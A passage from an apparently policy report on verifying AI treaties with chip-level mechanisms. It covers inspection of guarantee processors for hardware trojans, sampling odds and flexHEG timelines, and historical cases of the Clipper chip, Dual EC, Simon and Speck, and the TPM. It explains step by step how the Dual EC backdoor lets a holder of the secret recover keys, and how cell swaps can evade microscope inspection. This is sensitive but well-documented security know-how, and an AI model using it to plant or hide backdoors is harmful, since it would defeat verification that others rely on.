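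A rival can read the specification, simulate it and pay outsiders to attack it. If the design is small enough, engineers can also prove that its logic has particular properties. But these checks cover only the part the designers published. Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not controlling it. A state that found an exact copy of OpenTitan inside a processor would still need to find out how the rest of the processor used it.

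Software then converts the logic into a layout, a map of the transistors and wires that the factory will make. The rival could repeat the conversion and compare the results, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and converting one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The rival could also work backwards from the layout to the logic. Chip companies already do this when they investigate faults or patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list a dependable comparison of a scanned layout with the published logic among the open research problems, so for now the rival has to take part of the conversion on trust.

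Even if a chip's layout contains no malicious circuits, it can also leave room for a factory to add them. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, while three experts looked for ways to insert malicious circuits. ("7-nanometre" names a generation of chips, and lower numbers generally mean smaller parts.) Even the highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

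Aarne and Petrie propose strict international oversight of manufacturing. Factory machines would make only the agreed design unless an international representative authorised a change. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would have someone on site. A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor, and a random draw would decide which laboratory received which processors. All the procedures would be public. They argue that keeping them secret would help little, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

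Such oversight is much more realistic for some chips than for others. Harack and colleagues expect the leading manufacturers and their governments to resist any inspection that might expose trade secrets. They think rivals could more easily share production on older manufacturing lines, which are good enough for many monitoring devices. It is less clear whether those lines are good enough for a guarantee processor, which would have to handle all the traffic of a very fast AI chip. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

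A buyer cannot fully inspect a finished advanced chip and still use it. According to Harack and colleagues, no known method can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two such chips are identical, either. A state can dissect one chip and install another, but it has to take the word of the factory, or of the people who watched it, that the two are the same.

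A saboteur could next tamper with the devices during assembly and transport. Aarne and Petrie would use tamper-evident packaging and assign finished devices to customers at random, so that the saboteur could not direct a bad batch to a chosen country. Inspectors would also attack sample devices to see whether the cases erased their keys. Passing this test shows only that a case resists the attacks the inspectors tried, so its owner cannot rule out that another attack would work.

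A rival would rely on attestation to check the firmware. Baker and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the firmware takes its own fingerprint and a malicious version might report the fingerprint of a clean one. Inspectors could dissect some devices and read the memory that holds the earliest start-up code. They would also need a correct fingerprint for comparison, which Baker and colleagues suggest the inspector and the owner could produce together. The inspectors would then have to check that the software the manufacturer ships matches the approved source code, a problem that also arises with ordinary network equipment.

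Signing keys are the hardest part to verify by inspection, and a chip's designer normally holds the one that authorises its updates. Baker and colleagues recommend a way to revoke keys, which would limit the damage after someone discovered that a key had been stolen or abused. A rival could watch the parties create a key and inspect where they stored it. But Harack and colleagues call it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data, and a key is very short. If several parties had to sign each update, one stolen key would not be enough to authorise it, but any party could block it.

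### How many chips to cut open

Because the most thorough examinations destroy the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose that an attacker slips *n* altered devices into production and that inspectors select each device with probability *p*. One altered device escapes selection with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of selecting at least one altered device = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

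Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices have been altered, the chance of selecting at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (They give the correct percentage, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance of selecting none.) The chance is about 95% with 3,000 altered devices, 10% with 100, and 1% with ten.

This rate of sampling would deter a government that needed thousands of altered chips to train a model in secret, but would do little against an attacker who needed only a few. Aarne and Petrie say that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and a single altered device would have a 99.9% chance of escaping selection. Inspectors would have to destroy about a quarter of all production to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of ten altered devices.

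Selecting an altered device helps only if inspectors then detect the alteration. Suppose they recognise each altered device they open with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance of catching the attacker is then 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If *d* is one half, the 63% chance in the example falls to 39%. If the alteration is invisible under the microscope, *d* is zero, and inspectors would miss it even if they opened every device in the factory.

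Comparing devices with the agreed design could not reveal a backdoor in the design itself. Every device would contain the backdoor, so inspectors would be sure to select one that had it, but every device would still match the design.

### Comparing real chips with their layouts

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well examiners can detect alterations in real chips. Thorben Moos had designed four chips and had them manufactured in four generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, which made the chips differ from the files as they would have if someone in the factory had tampered with them.

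Moos made 40 changes, ten per chip, by adding logic cells where the design had only filler or replacing one cell with another. A logic cell is a small standard block of transistors that performs a simple logical operation. The changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells. Another team, which did not know where the changes were, ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the design.

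| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. That is impressive for a few days' microscope work per chip, and a person could check a few hundred false alarms by hand. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* attributes the misses partly to image quality. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better software to improve the detection rate.

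Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of that expectation in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They analysed the same images with a new method and found all the original changes, including the three that the first team had missed. But they also found that some cells with different functions look identical or almost identical in these images. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, where they could not distinguish five pairs of cell types with their method. They had averaged many images of each type to remove noise, so they concluded that the similarity came mainly from the cells themselves. They then showed, in design files, that an attacker could disable an important security protection in a processor by swapping a handful of such cells.

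Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers identify the lookalike cells in advance and leave them out, which they expect to have very little effect on chip area or speed. However, someone has to make that decision before manufacture. The cells usually come from the factory's own library, so a published description of the logic is not enough to determine which ones the layout will use. This is a practical argument for involving the rival early, since a state that helps to design a device can insist on cells that its inspectors can tell apart, but it cannot change the cells in a finished device.

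Neither experiment tests for a dishonest designer. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, as do Dorschel and colleagues. Both studies look for cells that someone added or exchanged. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a fully malicious factory could make subtler changes to the material of the transistors. More sensitive microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but applying it to an entire chip would be expensive and difficult.

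An AI processor would also be much harder to inspect than these chips. The Bochum team examined regions of one to two square millimetres and photographed only one layer, whereas Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security module, or taking many copies of a chip and removing a different number of layers from each so that several microscopes can work at once. Using many copies would save time, but it assumes that the copies are identical, which nobody can currently prove. Scanning a small module is more promising, and this favours flexHEG's separate processor over a function embedded in the AI chip.

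A neutral laboratory could therefore usefully certify a simple guarantee processor made on an older manufacturing line, especially if it was designed for easy inspection. The laboratory could certify that the sampled devices matched the design, within the limits of the microscope. For a leading AI chip, it would have to rely much more on what observers had seen in the factory.

### How soon flexHEG could be ready

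Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, grades 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It grades flexHEG's verification functions as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Software-based location checks are closer to use, and governments could already carry out physical inspections. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature.

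Estimates of development time differ widely. Ansari takes the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the new hardware to become widespread. Work that began in earnest in spring 2026 would then produce broad coverage between late 2031 and 2034. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would avoid much of the wait for new ones.

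Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work, and that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These forecasts are compatible with Ansari's longer timetable because the two concern different products. A monitor on a network cable is much easier to build than a sealed case that can withstand attack by a government laboratory. Petrie and colleagues themselves say that early versions of flexHEG may have to compromise on security.

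Funding is another constraint, because the sums are small for equipment that has to resist a major power. Baker and colleagues report that researchers received $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG in 2024, and that funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in general in 2025.

Ansari would make the task easier by requiring only that an attack on the case leave evidence inspectors could later find, rather than that the case be impossible to open. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals in much the same way. This would help a state that worried about its rival cheating with the rival's own devices, but not one that worried about a hidden function inside the device on its own premises, because that function could operate without anyone touching the case.

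If a crisis made both governments want verification within months, they would have to start with existing parts. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to do so by adopting an interim standard that is better than nothing and replacing it later. This first version of the device would be the least trustworthy, and a suspicious state would have less time to examine it than any later version.

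## Three encryption designs from the US National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, so outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose an encryption design from the agency serves. Three of the designs that the NSA has put forward for wide use since 1993 differed in openness. The agency kept the Clipper chip's algorithm secret. It let standards bodies publish Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers, but did not explain where two of the method's constants came from. It published the ciphers Simon and Speck in full but would not release its own analysis of them.

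None of the three designs began as an export control, but all of them raised the fear of hidden access that Chinese regulators later voiced about the H20. Most of the objectors were American companies and citizens, or experts from allied countries. They had less reason to fear the US government than Chinese officials do, so their trust should have been easier to win.

### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. Manufacturers would build it into telephones, where it would encrypt calls strongly but give investigators who had legal authority a way to listen. Nvidia cited the chip in 2025 as a warning against kill switches.

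For each call, the chips used a new session key to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Each chip also sent a short "law enforcement access field". This contained the chip's identifying number and the session key, which was encrypted with a key unique to that chip. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that law enforcement also held.

The government split each chip's unique key into two components and stored one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the other at the Treasury. An investigator would decrypt the field with the family key, read the chip's number, and obtain both components by showing legal authority. The investigator would then use the combined components to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

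Because Skipjack was secret, the government asked outsiders to vouch for it. NIST invited 11 experts, who would need security clearances, and six declined. The other five wrote *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), which found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher in the next 30 to 40 years. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, while DES, the standard cipher of the day, had a 56-bit key, so an attacker who tried every key would have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for breaking Skipjack this way to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

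The reviewers also found no significant risk from quicker methods of attack, and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy. But they had only a few weeks, and wrote that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work. They therefore concentrated on how the agency had designed and evaluated the cipher, and added some tests of their own, which they ran on an NSA computer with help from agency staff. A sceptic had to trust five people who had relied partly on the NSA. Nobody abroad could repeat the work, because the government had classified Skipjack as not releasable to foreigners.

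The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), dated the next day, reports after several hours' analysis that an attacker could break a version with 16 rounds of scrambling, instead of the full 32, faster than by trying every key. Within a year cryptographers had extended theoretical attacks to 31 rounds. Nobody found a practical way to break all 32, so the invited reviewers' main conclusion held up. But they had not warned that the safety margin was so thin, which outsiders began to discover within a day.

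By then the plan had already failed. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that NIST had received 320 public comments on the plan, only two of them favourable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the numbers partly reflect a campaign, but they still show what people objected to. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counted 208 companies, industry groups and individuals who complained about the secret algorithm, the only group that the expert review could reassure. It also counted 209 who feared for individual rights, some of whom said that the government could not act as an independent holder of the keys.

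NIST explained that it could not publish the Skipjack cipher without defeating the purpose of the Clipper chip. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a compatible telephone that left out the access field. Location checks on AI chips do not have this problem, because they rely on secret keys rather than a secret design.

Historians disagree about what ended the scheme. Kehl and colleagues credit Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, who showed in 1994 that a user could bypass the access field and keep the strong encryption. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, none of whom named Blaze's discovery as decisive. Jarvis and Martin argue that American companies ended the policy because they expected foreign customers to reject products that the US government could decrypt. Their interviewees may have been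 defending their own records, and one, a former NSA technical director, did not think industry had much influence. The two accounts also cover different events. Blaze's discovery undermined the chip, but the government pursued other forms of "key escrow", meaning stored copies of users' keys, until about 1997.

In July 1996 the White House proposed a later version in which trusted private companies would hold the keys and each country would set its own rules for access. This partly met the complaint that Washington would hold everyone's keys, but the system's purpose was still to let governments read private messages. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, still declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission explicitly rejected it, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

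Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that companies might have made the idea commercially acceptable by, for example, keeping Turkish customers' keys in Turkey. Baker said nobody wanted to try it, so it is unknown how foreign governments would have responded to holding the keys themselves. *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports that NIST eventually retired the Clipper standard as obsolete.

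### How Dual EC could hide a secret in public

Encryption needs numbers that an attacker cannot predict. A random-number generator starts from a short secret, called its state, and uses it to produce a long series of outputs. Some outputs become secret keys, while others travel openly across the internet. Someone who sees the public outputs should not be able to work out the rest.

Dual EC does its calculations with points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points mathematicians can add together by a fixed rule. If P is a point and s is a number, sP means P added to itself s times. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s when the numbers are large enough. The standard gives two points, P and Q. Writing x( ) for the first coordinate of a point, each step takes the current state s and produces:

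output = x(sQ), with the first 16 of its 256 bits removed

next state = x(sP)

On these curves P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Ordinarily nobody could find it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* sets out what someone who did know d could do:

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and one of those points is sQ.
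2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the first coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state. Use it to predict the next output, and discard the candidate if the prediction is wrong.

An ordinary computer can do this easily. Once the attacker has the state, every later output follows, including the secret keys.

A designer who wants to know d can pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and calculate d from e. An honest designer could instead derive Q from some public text by a method that leaves nobody knowing d. Because d exists either way and both methods produce an ordinary-looking point, a reader of the standard cannot tell whether anyone knows d. Checking products against the standard would not help, because the danger comes from someone knowing d rather than from anything in the device.

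### How Dual EC became a standard

The records show that officials had an early warning. In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. He wrote that it could have been generated another way, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the exchange, which became public only in 2014.

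The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, had already drafted a standard for random-number generators without Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC. In 2005, ISO issued a standard that included Dual EC. NIST did the same in 2006, although two papers from European cryptographers had shown that the generator's outputs were not properly random.

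Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. NIST kept Dual EC and told one critic that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. That was a poor reason to keep it, since knowing them would have left no trace in the standard.

Certification made things worse. NIST allowed users to generate their own points, but Project Bullrun notes that a product could pass the government's security certification only with the published ones. Kelsey later said that, as far as anyone at NIST knew, nobody had used their own points. Any certifier following these rules, including a neutral one, would have had to reject a safer version and approve the suspect one.

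In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in one of its products. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues found in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* that a determined attacker who knew the secret could decrypt targeted web traffic. ISO and other standards bodies withdrew their approval.

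Nobody has published d, so the case against the NSA rests on its documents and conduct. Others can also exploit the same design. In 2012 intruders replaced the Q in firewall software from the American company Juniper Networks with their own, and Juniper did not disclose the tampering until 2015.

Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could easily have generated a new Q by an open method, which would have been a convincing answer to the suspicion. Even an open method leaves some room for cheating if the designer chooses it. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) examines the related problem of a saboteur who chooses the curve itself, and finds that the difficulty of sabotage depends on what kinds of justification the public will accept. With enough plausible methods to choose from, a saboteur can keep trying until one gives a weak curve. Two rival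 states could avoid this by agreeing on the method in advance and each contributing a random number to it.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013, the same month newspapers began reporting on the documents Edward Snowden leaked. Both are block ciphers, which encrypt data in pieces of a fixed size. The agency designed them for small, cheap devices, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. Each has ten versions, with blocks of 32 to 128 bits.

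The agency told Reuters that it wanted companies that sell to the US government to use the ciphers, and that they were more likely to do so if ISO adopted the ciphers. ISO approval would also help in foreign markets. Ashur and Luykx explain in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that a government can block products containing a foreign cipher it dislikes, but that World Trade Organization agreements urge governments to base such rules on international standards.

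The ISO working group on cryptography took up the proposal in Mexico City in October 2014. Only four countries answered its first request for views. The United States and Russia supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway opposed it. Russia, a rival of the United States, was willing to standardise an NSA design that two US allies opposed. It may simply have liked the precedent, since it had its own national ciphers to promote.

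In Jaipur a year later, about half the experts who commented said they did not yet understand the ciphers' security well enough, and many asked the NSA to explain its design. One designer replied that explaining it was not the designers' job. Two of the designers were also editors of the project and drafted the responses to objections, which gave them unusual power over the process. According to one account from the meeting, the head of the American delegation called Dual EC the "elephant in the room" and said it was time to move on.

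The agency did make concessions on the weakest versions. Small blocks are risky because they can reveal patterns after a device encrypts a moderate amount of data. The editors dropped the 48-bit versions in Abu Dhabi in October 2016, and the following spring, in Hamilton, New Zealand, they dropped all the others below 128 bits. The strongest versions remained, but the small ones had been the main reason to use the designs in tiny devices.

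In Hamilton the Americans also distributed a 22-page explanation of the design. Critics found that its security section mostly repeated published research by outsiders. The section included little about which attacks the NSA had tried or why it had chosen each cipher's number of rounds. In Ashur and Luykx's summary, the agency's position was that it could not release its internal analysis.

The number of rounds shows why this mattered. A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that remains beyond the reach of the best attack. The version of Simon with a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. The NSA wrote that the simplest attack paths stopped working at 37 rounds, that many paths acting together might reach up to 50% further, and that attackers could gain something more at the first and last rounds. Critics allowed one extra round at each end:

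37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds, which leaves a margin of about 15%

The agency had claimed margins of more than 25% for every version. When critics pointed out the discrepancy, it reduced the 50% allowance to 25% and said that the first figure had been very conservative:

37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 rounds, which leaves a margin of about 29%

Neither result describes an attack that anyone had carried out. But one assumption nearly doubled the margin, and the NSA defended the change partly by citing unpublished internal analysis.

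ISO members voted three times on the draft, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Summer 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The draft won enough support in the second ballot to advance. But in Berlin that autumn, experts asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer either question, and the working group ordered a third ballot. After that ballot failed, eight of the countries represented at the April 2018 meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft, and four abstained.

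In its written reasons, the working group said that the ciphers were "not properly motivated", that experts did not understand their security well enough, and that the designers had refused requests for more information. It also worried about ISO's reputation and about a quarrel that was spreading to other projects. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality.

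### Why ISO rejected them

Several delegates openly objected to the source. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate who had also worked on the 1998 analysis of Skipjack, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers" (Menn, 2017, *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*). Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked how ISO could expect people to use algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard only a few years earlier.

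The delegates distrusted the NSA because of its record, not simply because it was American or an intelligence agency. ISO had earlier standardised SHA-2, a family of NSA-designed hash functions, which compute digital fingerprints of data. Dual EC changed how delegates treated the agency. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported Simon and Speck because nobody had managed to break them, but told Menn that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers contained backdoors.

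Both ciphers use a few very simple operations, which was a technical reason to doubt that they hid a backdoor. Ashur and Luykx record the joke that a backdoor would have to go in one of two elementary logic steps. It was more plausible that the NSA knew a method of attack that academics had not yet discovered, and publishing the ciphers could not rule that out. Sharing the agency's analysis would have shown other governments what it knew about breaking ciphers, so its silence is only weak evidence that the ciphers had a flaw.

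The NSA probably lost the decision because of the missing analysis. Many of the countries that voted no gave this as a reason, as did the working group when it cancelled the project. Most voting countries approved the draft on every ballot, and the third would have passed if a fuller answer had won over just one or two more. The opponents insisted on an answer because they distrusted the NSA, and secrecy kept them from getting one. The record does not show whether Dunkelman and Wenzel-Benner would have changed their votes if they had received it.

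The ciphers were also easy to refuse because alternatives existed. AES, which most of the world already uses, is good enough for the vast majority of purposes, and ISO had already standardised two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA. Ashur and Luykx give both "lack of necessity" and "erosion of trust" as conclusions. Even Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers.

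In November 2018, seven months after the rejection, another part of ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses and shops. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* explains that these tags have so little power and circuitry that encrypting their signals is difficult. The NSA had still not released its analysis of the ciphers it had designed, but the specialists in automatic identification who made this decision had a practical use for very small ciphers. They may also have been less concerned about Dual EC than the cryptographers whose own standard it had compromised.

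### Chinese and Russian ciphers

ISO has standardised designs from governments that distrust each other. Its 2018 standard for hash functions includes China's SM3 and Russia's Streebog, and in 2021 it added the Chinese cipher SM4 to its main standard for block ciphers. The working group that rejected Simon and Speck is responsible for both standards.

Streebog also contains a part that its designers have not satisfactorily explained, a published table that replaces each possible byte with another. The Russian cipher Kuznyechik uses the same table. The designers described the table as the result of a random search. In 2016 cryptographers reported that it had a hidden structure, and in 2019 one of them, Léo Perrin, found a simpler and stronger pattern that a random search would almost never produce. Nobody has found an attack that uses the pattern, and it could have an innocent explanation.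 But specialists took years to find these patterns, even though the table had been public since 2012.

In the same year, ISO approved a Russian design with an unexplained structure and rejected American designs in which nobody had found such a structure. This weakens the idea that delegates turn down ciphers because they come from foreign security services. The comparison is loose, however, because the votes concerned different kinds of algorithm, Perrin's stronger result came after Streebog's approval, and Russia had not been caught sabotaging an ISO standard. ISO approval also does not oblige anyone to rely on a cipher. China can vote for an American design and still require Chinese ciphers at home, and some devices make this possible by letting national algorithms be swapped in.

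### Publishing a design and justifying it

To judge whether the choices in an open specification are safe, a rival may need to know how the designers made them and what the designers know about the alternatives. Providing this information would have meant generating one point by a public procedure for Dual EC, and listing the attacks that the NSA had tried and how far each one got for Simon and Speck.

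The designers of an AI chip mechanism would face similar questions about how they generated its keys, or why they used a pair of logic cells that inspectors cannot tell apart. It would be best to agree on the answers before there is a finished product to defend. A company might hesitate to answer because of trade secrets, but it could show those to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. An intelligence agency would find this harder, because its best evidence that a design is safe may be its knowledge of how to break similar ones. A government that wanted a rival to accept a chip mechanism would therefore do better to keep its intelligence agency out of the design.

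## The Trusted Platform Module and China's own version

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most commercial PCs and servers. It already performs a simple form of the attestation that AI chip mechanisms would need. In 2007 China's encryption regulator moved to stop foreign companies from making or selling such chips in China, but in 2015 China voted to make the American-led TPM design an international standard.

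### What the module records and signs

A TPM creates cryptographic keys and stores them where the computer's other software cannot copy them. It also records which software the computer started with. At start-up, the first piece of firmware computes a digital fingerprint of the next program and sends it to the TPM before running that program. Each program does the same for the one after it, until the operating system is running. The TPM adds every fingerprint to a register:

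new value = hash(old value followed by new fingerprint)

If malicious software loads halfway through startup, its fingerprint is already in the register. To hide it, the attacker would have to find further inputs that return the register to its clean value, which is practically impossible.

When a verifier asks for attestation, the TPM signs the register values together with a random number from the verifier, so the computer cannot reuse an old answer.

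As with other attestation, malicious firmware could report a clean fingerprint, and the TPM would sign a false record. The registers record only which programs the computer loaded, so a TPM alone could not measure the size of a training run.

The designers also did not try to protect the TPM against an attacker with physical access to the chip. *History of the TPM* (Arthur, Challener and Goldman, 2015) explains that they left physical protection for manufacturers to compete on. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky said he had extracted secrets from a TPM after six months' work, an effort that a government wanting to forge its treaty reports could match.

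### The American consortium and the Chinese restrictions

Five American companies (AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft) founded the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 to develop and publish the TPM specification. IBM was the first to put TPMs in its PCs, HP and Dell soon followed, and by 2005 it was hard to find a commercial PC without one.

China's regulator for commercial encryption reports to both the Communist Party's General Office and the State Council, the country's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). In 2007 it began to treat TPMs as core encryption products. According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, this barred foreign companies and Chinese-registered companies with foreign investment from making or selling them in China. The restriction depended on what the chip did and who made it, not on finding a flaw in its design.

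China already had an alternative in the Hengzhi chip, a government design that did much the same work as a TPM but did not follow the consortium's specification. Lenovo sold PCs that contained it. In September 2006 Hengzhi had no public specification, while anyone could read the American-led one. Chinese officials knew more about Hengzhi than outsiders did, but they did not favour the design that was more open to the public.

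The regulator later published a specification for a Chinese counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The TCM uses the Chinese algorithms SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. The first version of the interface standard dates from 2012, and the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020) replaced it in July 2021.

### How version 2.0 made room for Chinese algorithms

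A Chinese manufacturer of the first TPMs had little choice of algorithm. Version 1.2 of the specification required RSA for public-key encryption and relied throughout on SHA-1, a hash function designed by the NSA. Around 2005, cryptographers published the first significant attack on SHA-1. The attack did not affect the way TPMs used the function, but the consortium expected later attacks to be stronger and started work on version 2.0.

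In the new version, each key or fingerprint has a short identifier for the algorithm it uses. A manufacturer can add an algorithm under a new identifier without changing the commands. Arthur and colleagues trace this change to the attack on SHA-1 and do not mention China, so the feature that suited Chinese regulators seems to have begun as an ordinary engineering change.

Chinese companies then helped add to the options. The Trusted Computing Group said after a 2016 summit in Beijing that it had run a regional forum with Chinese businesses and academics since 2009. According to the group's own history, a 2020 draft added SM2 encryption, based on a proposal from the forum's members and comments from ISO's national bodies on the 2015 edition. Software support is now routine. For example, the manual for a set of open-source TPM tools in Debian, a version of Linux, lists SM3 alongside SHA-256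 and SM4 alongside AES.

Local companies could also make the chips. An attendee's notes, *Summary of 2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit*, describe a Microsoft engineer demonstrating a TPM 2.0 chip from the Chinese manufacturer Nationz Technologies. Other speakers described a Huawei server that supported both the TPM and the TCM, and the Chinese operating system NeoKylin, which used TPM 2.0.

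Local manufacture changes who controls the chip. A TPM's manufacturer usually installs a unique key in the chip, signs the certificate that authenticates the key, and issues firmware updates. A company under Chinese law has those powers over a Nationz chip, while an American company has them over an Nvidia chip.

The two countries did not need a common certifier either. ISO approved the text of the specification, not individual chips. Chip certification is closer to two national systems than to a neutral one. Some TPMs have certificates under US government standards, while one Chinese server maker at the Beijing summit advertised a domestic module certified by China's encryption regulator.

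A chip can conform to the specification without supporting every algorithm in it, but the consortium's profile for ordinary PCs requires SHA-256, RSA and AES. A Chinese manufacturer that wants to sell into that market has to include those three alongside any Chinese algorithms.

A treaty would also change how algorithms are chosen. In a PC, the algorithm protects the owner's secrets, so it makes sense for the owner's government to choose it. But if a Chinese data centre reported to American inspectors, the inspectors would have to believe that nobody in China could forge the signature on the report. A Chinese algorithm might worry them as much as an American one worries Beijing. The device could sign every report twice, with one algorithm from each side, much as flexHEG could use duplicate components from each bloc.

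### The votes of 2009 and 2015

The consortium submitted both versions to ISO through a procedure for specifications that an outside organisation has already finished. The consortium remains responsible for maintaining the text, and national standards bodies vote on it. Approval requires at least 75% of the votes cast, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009).

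| | 2009 standard (TPM 1.2) | 2015 standard (TPM 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Public specification | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithms | RSA and SHA-1 required | Several options, including SM2, SM3 and SM4 |
| China | Vote not established | Approved |
| Germany | Later said that the standard met its requirements | Asked for the draft to be withdrawn |

China's vote in 2009 is uncertain because the consortium's history of the standard does not record how any country voted. China restricted foreign chips in 2007, but that does not prove it objected at ISO. With a 75% threshold, the standard could have passed even if China had objected. The record does support a change in China's position, from restricting foreign chips in 2007 to approving the new specification in 2015.

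The second vote is well documented. The Trusted Computing Group named 23 countries that approved TPM 2.0, including China, Russia and the United States.

Germany was not among the countries listed as approving the standard, though the list does not show whether it voted no or abstained. In October 2014 DIN, the German standards body, had asked for the draft to be withdrawn because it did not meet the federal government's requirements, particularly on "the necessary controllability of the protected ICT system". DIN added that the 2009 standard met those requirements.

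One likely source of the German concern is that version 2.0 gives the computer's firmware its own set of keys in the TPM, so the computer's manufacturer can use the chip whatever operating system the owner installs. Germany is home to Infineon, a leading TPM maker, but local manufacture did not resolve the concern because a German-made chip could still sit in a foreign-made computer running Windows. China was better placed to supply every layer, since it had companies making the chips, the servers and an operating system.

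### Why China approved version 2.0

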